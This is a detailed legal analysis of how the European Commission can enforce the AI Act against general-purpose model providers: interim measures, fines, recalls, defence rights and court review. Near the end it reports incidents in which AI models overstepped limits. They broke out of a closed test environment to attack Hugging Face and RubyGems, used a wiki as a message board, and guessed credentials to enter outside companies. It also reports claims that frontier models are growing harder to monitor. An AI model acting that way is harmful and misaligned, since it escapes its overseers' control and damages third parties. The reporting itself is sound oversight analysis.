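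The Commission can order an interim measure only if a model is dangerous and there are signs of a breach. The breach condition should be easy to meet for a model with systemic risk, because its provider has a broad duty to assess and reduce that risk. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have duties about documentation and copyright. If one of these models turned out to be dangerous, the Commission might have to rely on a gap in its documentation to stop it.

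Uuk asked the Commission to confirm that interim measures also apply to models already on the market. The final text doesn't confirm this explicitly, but its wording probably covers models that customers already use, because the Act uses "making available on the market" for any commercial supply of a model, not just the first.

Uuk also called it "arbitrary" to limit interim measures to the period before proceedings, because investigations of complex models take time and a serious risk may appear halfway through. The Commission kept the limit. If it opens proceedings in March and discovers an urgent danger in April, it can request a restriction under Article 93 but cannot order a new interim measure. The regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures and has no rule on whether an existing order ends when proceedings begin.

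### Whether an implementing regulation can create this power

The European Parliament and the Council passed the AI Act and left the Commission to fill in details. The Commission may not use that mandate to give itself new powers.

In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the industry association CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, not models. It asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3), or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and give providers a hearing. Article 5(3) contains neither requirement.

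The wording of the mandate supports the objection. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission's other mandate concerns evaluations. An order to keep a model off the market is neither a fine nor an evaluation, and the Commission must issue it before fine proceedings begin. The preamble explains most of the regulation's provisions but does not mention interim measures.

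Uuk takes the opposite view, that Article 5(3) merely "clarifies" that the Commission may act swiftly, in line with the precautionary principle in EU law. Article 93 offers some support for this view because it already lets the Commission request a restriction at any time and without an evaluation, whereas Article 5(3) requires urgency, a risk of serious damage and signs of a breach. On this reading, the regulation only adds conditions to a power that the Act already contains. However, Article 93 provides for requests, while Article 5(3) provides for orders.

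An old competition case gives the Commission another argument. Camera Care, a British company, wanted the Commission to make the camera manufacturer Hasselblad supply it during an investigation, according to European Court of Justice documents. The competition regulation of the time, Regulation 17, did not mention interim measures. The Court still ruled that the regulation included the power to take those that were "indispensable", as the British prime minister said in a written answer (Hansard, 1980). If the Court reasoned the same way about the AI Act, the power would come from the Act itself, and the implementing regulation would only set out how to use it.

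These two defences are hard to combine. An unwritten power to order a quick restriction is indispensable only if Article 93 doesn't already allow one, and in that case Article 5(3) does add something new. The legislators also know how to grant such a power expressly, as they did for competition cases in Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 and for AI systems in the AI Act.

The objection therefore seems strong if the Commission treats Article 5(3) as an independent power, but it is much weaker if the Commission uses the provision to request a restriction that Article 93 would allow anyway. The choice also affects the penalty, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim measures under the implementing regulation. If a provider ignored an order based on Article 5(3) alone, the Commission would have to fine it for the underlying breach.

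The Commission could avoid the dispute by sending an urgent request under Article 93, which Article 5(2) of the regulation expressly allows before proceedings open. But the Commission might not use even an undisputed power often. Vesterdorf (2019), a former president of the EU's General Court, notes in *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?* that the Commission had not imposed interim measures in any competition case since 2001, although it had an express power to do so for much of that time.

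### Fines under Article 101

The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act, gives an inadequate answer, refuses an evaluation or ignores a measure, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A company that checks its figures carefully and still gives the Commission a wrong one should therefore not face a fine.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act without first requesting a measure. The "relevant provisions" presumably include Article 55, so despite the gap in Article 93, the Commission could still fine a provider that neglects safety testing or incident reporting.

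The same ceiling applies to all four grounds. Christoph, writing in *Lawfare*, gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* places those figures in Article 99(5), which punishes companies for giving false information to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify certain products. The difference is large:

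| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum under Article 101 | Maximum if the lower tier applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | €200 million |

The ceiling is 7.5% of the smaller company's turnover. The larger company could be fined three times as much for refusing an evaluation as the lower tier would allow.

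The maximum fine can depend even more on whose turnover counts. Christoph calculates a maximum of over €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, assuming that the whole group's turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" and doesn't mention parent companies. In competition cases the Commission uses group turnover, and it would probably try to do the same here. Otherwise a large group could reduce its maximum fine by placing its models in a subsidiary with little revenue.

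When setting a fine, the Commission must keep it proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments made under Article 93 or a code of practice. It has five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose the fine. Requests for information or access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings restart this period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings can extend this limit further.

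The Commission may be unable to impose penalties that grow each day a company refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally work this way, but Uuk points out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out when the Commission could impose them or how high they could be. The Digital Services Act specifies both. Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap, but the final regulation still mentions the payments only in its rules on limitation periods.

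This could make it profitable to ignore a withdrawal request. Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion earns a quarter of that, €5 billion a year, from EU customers of one model. That is about €13.7 million a day, so after 44 days the revenue from keeping the model on sale would exceed the maximum fine of €600 million. The calculation leaves out costs, reputational damage and any further fine for continued refusal. Even so, a daily penalty would make delay less attractive.

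### From a qualified alert to a recall

Suppose the scientific panel suspects that a new model with systemic risk gives untrained people useful help in making a dangerous virus. The provider offers the model only through an API. A full procedure could look like this:

| Step | Time limit in law |
|---|---|
| The panel votes to send a qualified alert | None |
| The AI Office decides whether to act | Two weeks from receiving a complete alert |
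| The AI Office informs the Board | Before it acts, but no number of days |
| The Commission requests information (optional) | The Commission sets the provider's deadline |
| The AI Office consults the Board, and the Commission requests access to the model | The Commission sets the provider's deadline |
| Evaluators test the model | None |
| The AI Office holds a structured dialogue (optional) | None |
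| The Commission requests a recall | None |
| If the provider refuses, the Commission sends preliminary findings | The provider has at least 21 days to reply |
| The Commission imposes a fine | Five years, which can restart up to a total of ten |

The two-week limit is less strict than it looks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office can ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel provides it. If the AI Office decides to act, a rapporteur and two other experts advise the Commission on the measures.

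If a complete alert arrives on 1 March, the AI Office must decide by 15 March. If the provider then has two weeks to open access, testing takes six weeks and the dialogue takes two, the Commission could request a recall on 24 May, twelve weeks after the alert, or later if the provider has a right to be heard first. The law fixes only the first two weeks, and the rest depends on how quickly the Commission works and what deadlines it sets.

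Read literally, Article 93 would let the Commission act faster and request a restriction in mid-March without testing the model, if it could show that this was necessary and appropriate. It could also order an interim measure if the first evidence pointed to a breach of Article 55. Either step would carry more legal risk than testing first, since the provider could reply that nobody outside the company had yet tested the model.

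### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

If a model runs only on its provider's servers, withdrawal and recall are almost the same. The provider turns off access for customers in the EU, and nobody there has a copy. Products built on the model also stop working unless their makers can switch to another model. CCIA Europe raised this effect on "downstream applications" as an objection to interim measures.

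Downloadable weights are files that anyone can copy and run on their own computers, even offline. The software association BSA (2026) points out that an openly licensed model may be running in thousands of places across the EU while its original provider no longer hosts it. BSA was objecting to the Commission's demand for access to hosting infrastructure, but a recall would face the same problem, because the provider often doesn't know who has the files and can't delete them.

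The Act does not define the recall of a model. It defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. If the same idea applies to models, a provider would have to make a serious effort but would not have to guarantee that every copy disappears. It could:

- remove the weights from its own website and its accounts on sharing platforms;
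- ask platforms to take down copies and modified versions that other people have uploaded;
- warn known users and tell them to delete the model;
- release a safer version to replace it.

These steps would probably persuade many businesses to stop using the model, since they have customers and reputations to protect. But the steps would do little to stop someone who wants the model for its dangerous abilities. That person can keep the old files, and may be able to remove the new version's added safeguards by retraining it.

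The Commission can direct Article 93 measures only at providers, not at platforms that share a model or people who have downloaded it. National authorities can act against unsafe AI systems built on the model, but they would have to find those systems one at a time.

CCIA Europe calls interim measures potentially "technically unworkable" for open-source models. An order to retrieve every copy would be unworkable, but a provider can comply with an order to stop offering new downloads. A provider that does everything in its power to comply should not be fined for the copies that remain, because it has not intentionally or negligently ignored the request. The Commission could still fine the provider for the original release if it had failed to assess and reduce the risk as Article 55 requires.

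Timing therefore matters far more for open-weight models than for models behind an API. After a three-month investigation, an API provider can still cut off access, but thousands of people may already have downloaded an open model. Only an order issued before release can keep the weights out of circulation, and it is uncertain whether the Commission has the power to issue one.

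## How a provider can defend itself

A provider starts defending itself at the first request for information, when it has to work out how much it must reveal. Its main hearing comes later, before the Commission requests a corrective measure or imposes a fine. It can then challenge the decision in the EU courts.

### Answering questions without admitting a breach

Companies have only a narrow right to silence in EU law. The leading judgment is *Orkem* (1989), about a French chemical company that the Commission suspected of fixing the prices of thermoplastics with its competitors. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could make Orkem hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if this helped to prove the case against it. But the Commission could not make Orkem give answers that amounted to admitting the infringement. For example, it could ask about the producers'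 meetings and who attended them, but not about the measures the producers had taken together to support price increases.

Article 91 of the AI Act doesn't mention a right to silence, but the EU courts would probably apply *Orkem*, because they derived that rule from the general rights of defence. The Commission could then ask a provider when it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and what the results were, but it couldn't ask the provider to confirm that it had released the model in breach of Article 55. The provider would still have to hand over an internal email in which an engineer admits the breach, because the email is an existing document.

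Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €50,000 for failing to cooperate with an insider-dealing investigation, in addition to fining him for insider dealing. The Court held that people may refuse to answer questions if the answers could establish their own liability for an offence with penalties of a criminal nature, but they may not refuse to appear or use delaying tactics. The Court kept the weaker *Orkem* rule for companies, so *Consob* would mainly help an individual who develops and releases a model alone. Employees of a large provider would rarely need it, since fines under Article 101 apply to the provider.

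Under a separate line of cases, a company can also withhold legal advice about its defence if the advice comes from an independent lawyer entitled to practise in the European Economic Area. The protection does not cover advice from in-house lawyers, as the Court confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), or from lawyers qualified only in the United States. This matters for the American companies that make most of the leading models, because their in-house lawyers may have written much of the advice on whether a release was lawful.

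### Protecting trade secrets

A provider can't withhold information from the Commission merely because it is a trade secret, but the Act restricts what the authorities may do with it. The basic confidentiality rule (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*) covers everyone involved in applying the Act and explicitly protects source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

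Outside experts have the same duty to delete data, and Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty binds them to professional secrecy even after their work ends.

Some companies may label far too much as secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcing the Act. Article 9 of the European Commission's implementing regulation addresses this by letting the Commission demand a justification for each document and a version with the secrets blacked out. If the company doesn't provide them, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

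If the Commission wants to disclose something that a company considers secret, the company has one week to object. The Commission can override the objection with a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing it. That gives the company just enough time to ask a court to stop the disclosure. CCIA Europe (2026) asked for extensions when many documents are in dispute, but Article 9 of the final text allows none.

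The software association BSA objects more fundamentally to giving evaluators a model's weights. It argues that regulators otherwise expect developers to guard the weights closely, and that the EU would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or weaker rule of law. It proposes controlled API access, joint testing or a secure environment in which the developer keeps custody of the weights. These arrangements would be enough for many tests, but tests that require retraining the model would be possible in a secure environment only if the developer allowed retraining there.

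Access logs also help a provider defend itself. BSA points out that without them, the provider can't check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) adds that the Commission may find it harder to justify a later measure without a record of how it tested the model. The Commission could solve most of the problem by keeping its own log and disclosing it after the test, but the regulation doesn't require this.

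### Objecting to an expert

A provider can object to an expert only on the criteria in the Act: expertise, independence from AI providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Article 3 of the implementing regulation refers to experts already "appointed", so it does not guarantee the provider a chance to object before the appointment. It also sets no deadline for the Commission to answer an objection.

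CCIA Europe worried that experts who evaluate several competing providers might leak one company's secrets to another. It also opposed appointing members of the scientific panel as evaluators. The final text allows both kinds of appointment. A panel member who voted for an alert could therefore later test the same model. That person might be independent of the industry but reluctant to find that the alert was wrong, so the provider would have to object on grounds of objectivity rather than independence.

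If the Commission rejects the objection, the provider can probably raise it again when it challenges the final decision in court. Suing immediately would be harder, because EU courts generally don't review preparatory steps separately.

### The hearing before a corrective measure

Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. That regulation is the EU's general law on checking products. Its Article 18, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), applies to "any measure, decision or order" and requires the authority to:

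- state the exact grounds;
- inform the company of the measure without delay, and of the available remedies and their deadlines;
- give the company at least ten working days to be heard before taking the measure.

The authority can skip the prior hearing if the case is too urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

In the earlier example of a model that helps people make a virus, the Commission was ready to request a recall on 24 May. If it offered a hearing only then, it would have to wait until about 7 June. It could avoid the delay by setting out its grounds during the structured dialogue, so that the two periods run at the same time. It could also rely on the urgency exception, but that would be hard to defend after spending twelve weeks on the case.

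Article 94 probably also provides the hearing that CCIA Europe found missing from the rule on interim measures, since an interim measure is a "decision or order" too. This may not help the provider much, because interim measures are for urgent cases, and the Commission can postpone the hearing when a case is urgent.

It is less clear whether the ten days also apply before the Commission demands access to a model. Read literally, "any measure, decision or order" includes an access decision. The Commission could reply that Article 92 already has its own procedure, with a reasoned request and a deadline, and that Article 18 is about measures against a product.

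### The procedure before a fine

The rules for fines are much more detailed. Under the European Commission's text, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out the provisional case against the provider, before imposing a fine under Article 101. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. CMS reported that the March draft set the minimum at 14 days. The Commission can extend the period on request but can ignore anything that arrives late.

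The reply may not exceed 50 pages, in at least 12-point type and with no more than 4,700 characters per page. That allows about 235,000 characters, or nearly 40,000 words in English. Annexes don't count toward the limit if they contain only evidence and are of proportionate length, so a provider can attach its test results there but not its legal arguments.

After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. Different people see different versions:

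| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | The documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, without other parties' secrets |
| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | In principle, all accessible documents on the file without redactions |
| Nobody on the provider's side | Internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the Board, the scientific panel and other authorities |

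The Commission can disclose material from the last row if that is necessary to prove an infringement. Otherwise, the provider may never see the discussions that led to a qualified alert against its model.

The outside advisers must sign terms of disclosure and may not tell the provider what they read in the confidential documents. If they take a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. These rules protect, for example, a customer that has complained and supplied its own sales figures. But they can also make the defence harder. If a competitor has sent the Commission a confidential test of the provider's model, the advisers can read it but can't ask the engineers who built the model why it gave those results.

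Within a week of getting access, the advisers may ask the Commission for a version of the documents that they can show the provider, or ask it to admit more advisers. The Commission grants either request only exceptionally, if it is indispensable to the defence. In exceptional cases it may also withhold a document from the advisers, and it may give redacted documents instead of full access to avoid disproportionate delay.

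CCIA Europe considered the disclosure rules too generous because they could expose source code and other secrets. Disclosure helps the association's members when they are under investigation, but their secrets may also be in the file of a case against someone else.

BSA criticised the lack of an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both of which exist in EU competition cases, but the final regulation adds neither. An oral hearing would be useful in disputes about model evaluations because the provider's engineers could question the evaluators directly about how they set up a test.

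Time limits on fines also protect providers. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but under the final text "any action" in an investigation restarts that period. CCIA Europe had wanted investigative steps to pause the period instead, and had asked for an exhaustive list of them. Uuk considered the limits appropriate and consistent with EU competition law and the Digital Services Act. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and attempts to collect it restart that period too.

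### A recall has the shorter procedure

For a large company, a recall can cost far more than a fine. The company in the earlier example earned €5 billion a year from EU customers of one model, so a year without them would cost it more than eight times its maximum fine in lost revenue. Yet its written rights before a recall are weaker:

| | Recall or other measure | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must provide | The exact grounds | Preliminary findings |
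| Minimum time to reply | Ten working days, or a later hearing if urgent | 21 days |
| Access to the file | No specific rule | Yes, after the preliminary findings |
| Court review | The court can annul the measure | The court can also change the amount |

The difference between ten working days and 21 days is small, normally one week. Access to the file matters more, because a provider facing a recall may know the Commission's conclusions without having seen the raw test results behind them.

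CCIA Europe comes closest to making this point, but it complains about the missing hearing for interim measures, not about recalls in general. BSA, Uuk and the Actuarial Association don't compare the two procedures in their responses, and none of the four disputes the contrast.

One reason for the difference is that a fine punishes past conduct and can wait, while a dangerous model may cause harm during a long procedure. Another is that the Act requires the Commission to write detailed safeguards only for fines. But the need for speed doesn't explain why a provider should have fewer rights when a recall is not urgent, especially as Article 18 already has an exception for emergencies.

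For AI systems, the new Articles 75c and 75d in Osborne Clarke's text require the AI Office to send preliminary findings and offer access to the file before it adopts a non-compliance decision, even one that only orders changes and imposes no fine. OpenAI would have these rights in such a case about ChatGPT, but the Act does not expressly give it the same rights in a case about the underlying model. However, the AI Office also has a market surveillance authority's ordinary powers over AI systems, and when it uses those, it may only have to offer the hearing under Article 18.

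A model provider could try to fill the gap with Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It gives everyone the right to be heard before an adverse individual measure and the right of access to their file, and these rights aren't limited to fines. The courts have required a hearing even where the rules didn't provide for one. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty. The Commission refused, and the rules gave the university no right to put its case. The Court declared the decision invalid, partly because the Commission had not heard the university.

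On this reading, the Commission would be wise to offer the provider access to the essential evidence before any recall that isn't urgent. This would delay the recall by a week or two, but without it a court could annul the whole measure for a procedural error.

### What changed after the consultation

Companies mostly asked for more time, narrower access and better protection of secrets. The Future of Life Institute, for which Uuk wrote, wanted stricter independence rules and more openness to the public. The final regulation gave each side part of what it wanted:

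| Request in April 2026 | Who asked | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least four weeks to reply to preliminary findings | CCIA Europe | 21 days |
| Exceptions to the 50-page limit | CCIA Europe | None |
| A right to object to experts | CCIA Europe | Added |
| An oral hearing and an independent hearing officer | BSA | Neither |
| A mandatory structured dialogue before access | BSA | Remains optional |
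| Declarations of interest from experts | Uuk | Added |
| A 12-month ban on experts joining AI providers after an evaluation | Uuk | None |
| Confidentiality for the names of complainants | Uuk | No specific rule |
| Published summaries of evaluations | Uuk | None |

Uuk also wanted researchers and civil society organisations to be able to submit evidence during proceedings. The regulation lets only downstream providers give their views, and only if their complaint led to the case and the Commission wants to close it. CCIA Europe opposed giving downstream providers even this limited right.

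The Actuarial Association of Europe and CCIA Europe both objected to the Commission's power to reopen closed cases. One ground for reopening a case is a significant change in a model's systemic risks, which may have nothing to do with the provider's conduct. For instance, criminals might find a new way to misuse a model two years after the Commission cleared it. The Actuarial Association suggested a time limit or a test based more on the provider's behaviour, but the final text contains neither. The Commission needs to be able to respond to a new danger, but it could do so by requesting a measure under Article 93, without reopening a case about a fine for the provider's earlier conduct.

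### Going to court

A provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, made a serious procedural error, broke EU law or misused its powers.

A provider should also be able to challenge in court a measure "requested" under Article 93. EU courts look at an act's legal effect, not its name, and ignoring such a request can lead to a fine. A provider that objects to a recall should sue promptly. If it waits for the fine, the court may refuse to consider whether the recall was lawful, because the deadline for challenging it has passed.

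Courts have wider powers over fines than over corrective measures. Under Article 101 they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks having to pay more. In 2007 the court slightly raised BASF's fine in a vitamin cartel case. If the Commission orders a recall that goes too far, the court can annul the order but can't require a filter instead. The Commission would have to decide what to do next.

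Suing does not suspend a Commission decision. The provider must apply for suspension separately and show that it has a plausible case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public interest in immediate enforcement. The judge can provisionally suspend the decision before the Commission has replied.

Lost revenue usually doesn't count as irreparable harm unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its position in the market. A start-up with a single model might meet that test, but a large group with other income would find it difficult. After winning its case, the group could claim damages, but only if the Commission's breach of the law was sufficiently serious. Fines are easier to put on hold, because the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee until the court has ruled.

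### How closely courts examine technical judgements

*Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) shows what a company can expect when it challenges a ban based on uncertain science. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster, out of concern that bacteria would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. Pfizer, the drug's only producer, sued and asked the court to suspend the ban. The court's president refused, giving public health priority over Pfizer's commercial interests. In its final judgment, more than three and a half years after Pfizer sued, the court upheld the ban.

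The court checked only whether the EU institutions had made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. It did not decide which scientists were right. The institutions could act before harm was fully proven, but they could not rely on mere conjecture and needed a risk assessment that was as thorough as possible. The EU's own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk, but the court allowed the institutions to depart from the committee's opinion if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

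The Commission would probably have similar discretion in judging whether a model poses a systemic risk. But Pfizer was challenging a general ban by the Council, and courts may look more closely at a decision against one company. In the merger case *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice required judges to check that the Commission's evidence was accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and supported its conclusions.

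A provider would have a better chance in court if it showed that the evaluators tested the wrong version of its model, or that the Commission ignored a contrary result, than if it asked the judges to choose between two experts. It should also give the Commission its evidence during the hearing, however short. Courts judge a decision by the facts at the time the Commission adopted it, so a later test may not help.

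## How the Commission has used its powers so far

So far, the Commission has publicly used only one of its powers over general-purpose AI models, the power to request information. It has announced no evaluation, corrective measure or fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026 that the Commission could open formal proceedings against the two companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies to its requests.

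The Commission has had similar powers under the Digital Services Act over large online platforms since 2023. Some cases under that Act have ended, so they give an idea of how long an AI case could take.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen announced them that week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but did not name the recipients. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed at its midday briefing on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 providers. Only 21 companies are listed as signatories to the Code of Practice, so at least ten recipients had not signed it.

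Some of the requests concern safety and security, and the others concern copyright and transparency, according to Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Virkkunen described the first requests to the scientific panel on 9 October, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports. She said they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The safety questions cover three topics:

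- security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of;
- external evaluation, meaning whether providers let independent outsiders test their models;
- how providers monitor the use of their models after release.

The copyright strand was mainly for companies that had stayed away from the AI Office's voluntary dialogues or had not published a summary of their training data. These cases should be much easier to decide, because the AI Office can see from a provider's website whether the summary exists, while it needs technical evidence to judge whether a test environment is secure.

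Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He had found the AI Office very cooperative before August. In his view, the requests show that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models have systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

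### When OpenAI and Anthropic received requests

In mid-September it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. The Commission said it was in close contact with both companies but did not say whether it had sent either one a request. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, wrote that the AI Office had mainly approached companies it was not yet in informal contact with.

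Virkkunen said in an interview with the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from both companies and from several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The agency's financial service carried the news on 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), so both companies had received requests by then.

The sources still disagree about when the first requests arrived. Bloomberg dates the requests about the incidents to October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent its requests after finding the documents insufficient. But Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models, which probably include OpenAI and Anthropic.

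The AI Office most likely sent both companies its general questions in August and then asked about the incidents in early October. It may instead have left them out of the August round because it was already talking to them.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These are factual questions, so the companies' narrow right to silence would hardly cover them.

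Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, though apparently not under the AI Act. ENISA doesn't enforce the Act, so its tests can't replace the evaluation the Commission needs before it requests mitigation measures.

Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the AI Office to go further. In an open letter to EU leaders, also signed by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties now depend largely on the companies' own declarations.

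### Models that reached outside systems

The questions about security follow a series of incidents in which AI models entered or used systems that belonged to other organisations:

| Company | What its models reached | When this became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Three outside organisations | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria | 5 September 2026 |
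| OpenAI | RubyGems, a library of software packages for the programming language Ruby | 11 September 2026 (it happened in May) |
| Google | Three companies | 18 September 2026 |

The incidents differed. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment to attack Hugging Face, while its agents used the Austrian wiki as a message board. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini found information online during a cybersecurity test and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. A stronger barrier around the test environment might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and clearer limits on which systems Gemini could enter might have been enough in Google's case.

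The scientific panel discussed such incidents with Virkkunen in October. Its members worried that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both points, citing Euronews. Raising a concern at a meeting doesn't have the legal effect of a qualified alert.

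### The missing report on RubyGems

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that the company had also filed a report about the Austrian wiki. But Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack. Outside researchers made that attack public about four months after it happened.

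Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The period begins when the provider learns that its model was involved, so the AI Office needs to find out when OpenAI learned this. The same question applies to the wiki incident. Regnier would not say when the report on that incident had arrived, and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly.

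OpenAI could argue that the RubyGems incident was not "serious". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack whose damage the victim quickly repairs may not meet that definition. The AI Office also counts major security breaches as serious incidents, but a court would have to decide whether the Act's wording allows this.

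Timing could also complicate a fine, because the duty to report already applied in May 2026 but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The Commission could argue that the breach continued for as long as OpenAI failed to report, and so was still going on when the power took effect. OpenAI could reply that any undue delay was complete by June, and that the Commission may not apply a penalty retroactively. The Commission's argument seems stronger if OpenAI knew of the incident and still hadn't reported it in September, because the AI Office needed the information just as much then.

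### Whether the Act covers models in testing

A bigger legal dispute is whether the Act covers models that a company has not yet released. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is a product law built around placing a product on the market.

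Much of the text supports the critics. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and the definition of such a model excludes those still in research or development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The measures in Article 93 also support them, since a provider can't withdraw or recall a model it has never supplied.

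The Commission can cite two provisions to argue that providers have duties before they release a model. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The duty to notify in Article 52 may apply before training ends. Both provisions would make little sense if providers could ignore everything that happens before release.

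Article 2(8) also says that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The Commission probably can't rely on this exception, because although OpenAI's test ended up on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI did not intend to try out its models there.

An unnamed Commission official argued more narrowly to Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the attack on it would qualify as affecting the EU market.

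This argument is hard to find in the text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company does not supply a model by losing control of it. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service. The argument would also make enforcement depend on who the victim is. Bot Mutiny mentions that OpenAI's agents also gained access to a Medicare portal in Australia. On the official's view, the Act might not cover that incident even if the same weakness in OpenAI's test environment caused both.

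The Commission has a better argument that does not depend on where the damage occurs. The exemption covers only testing "prior to" release, and companies keep testing models that they already sell. In its guidelines, the Commission treats all versions built on the same pre-training run as one model. If the escaped agents ran on a new version of a model that was already available in the EU, the exemption would not apply on that reading. The result therefore depends on which model the company was testing:

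| Model under test | Does the exemption protect the provider? |
|---|---|
| A model that the company never releases in the EU | Probably yes |
| A new model that the company releases later | Yes during the test, but after release the provider must be able to show how it dealt with risks from development |
| A new version of a model already on the EU market | Probably not, if the courts accept the Commission's view of what counts as one model |

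The second row is a compromise between Article 2(8) and Article 55. It lets companies do research freely, but if they sell a model in the EU, they must answer for how they developed it. It also fits Bloomberg's account, which cites people familiar with the matter as saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

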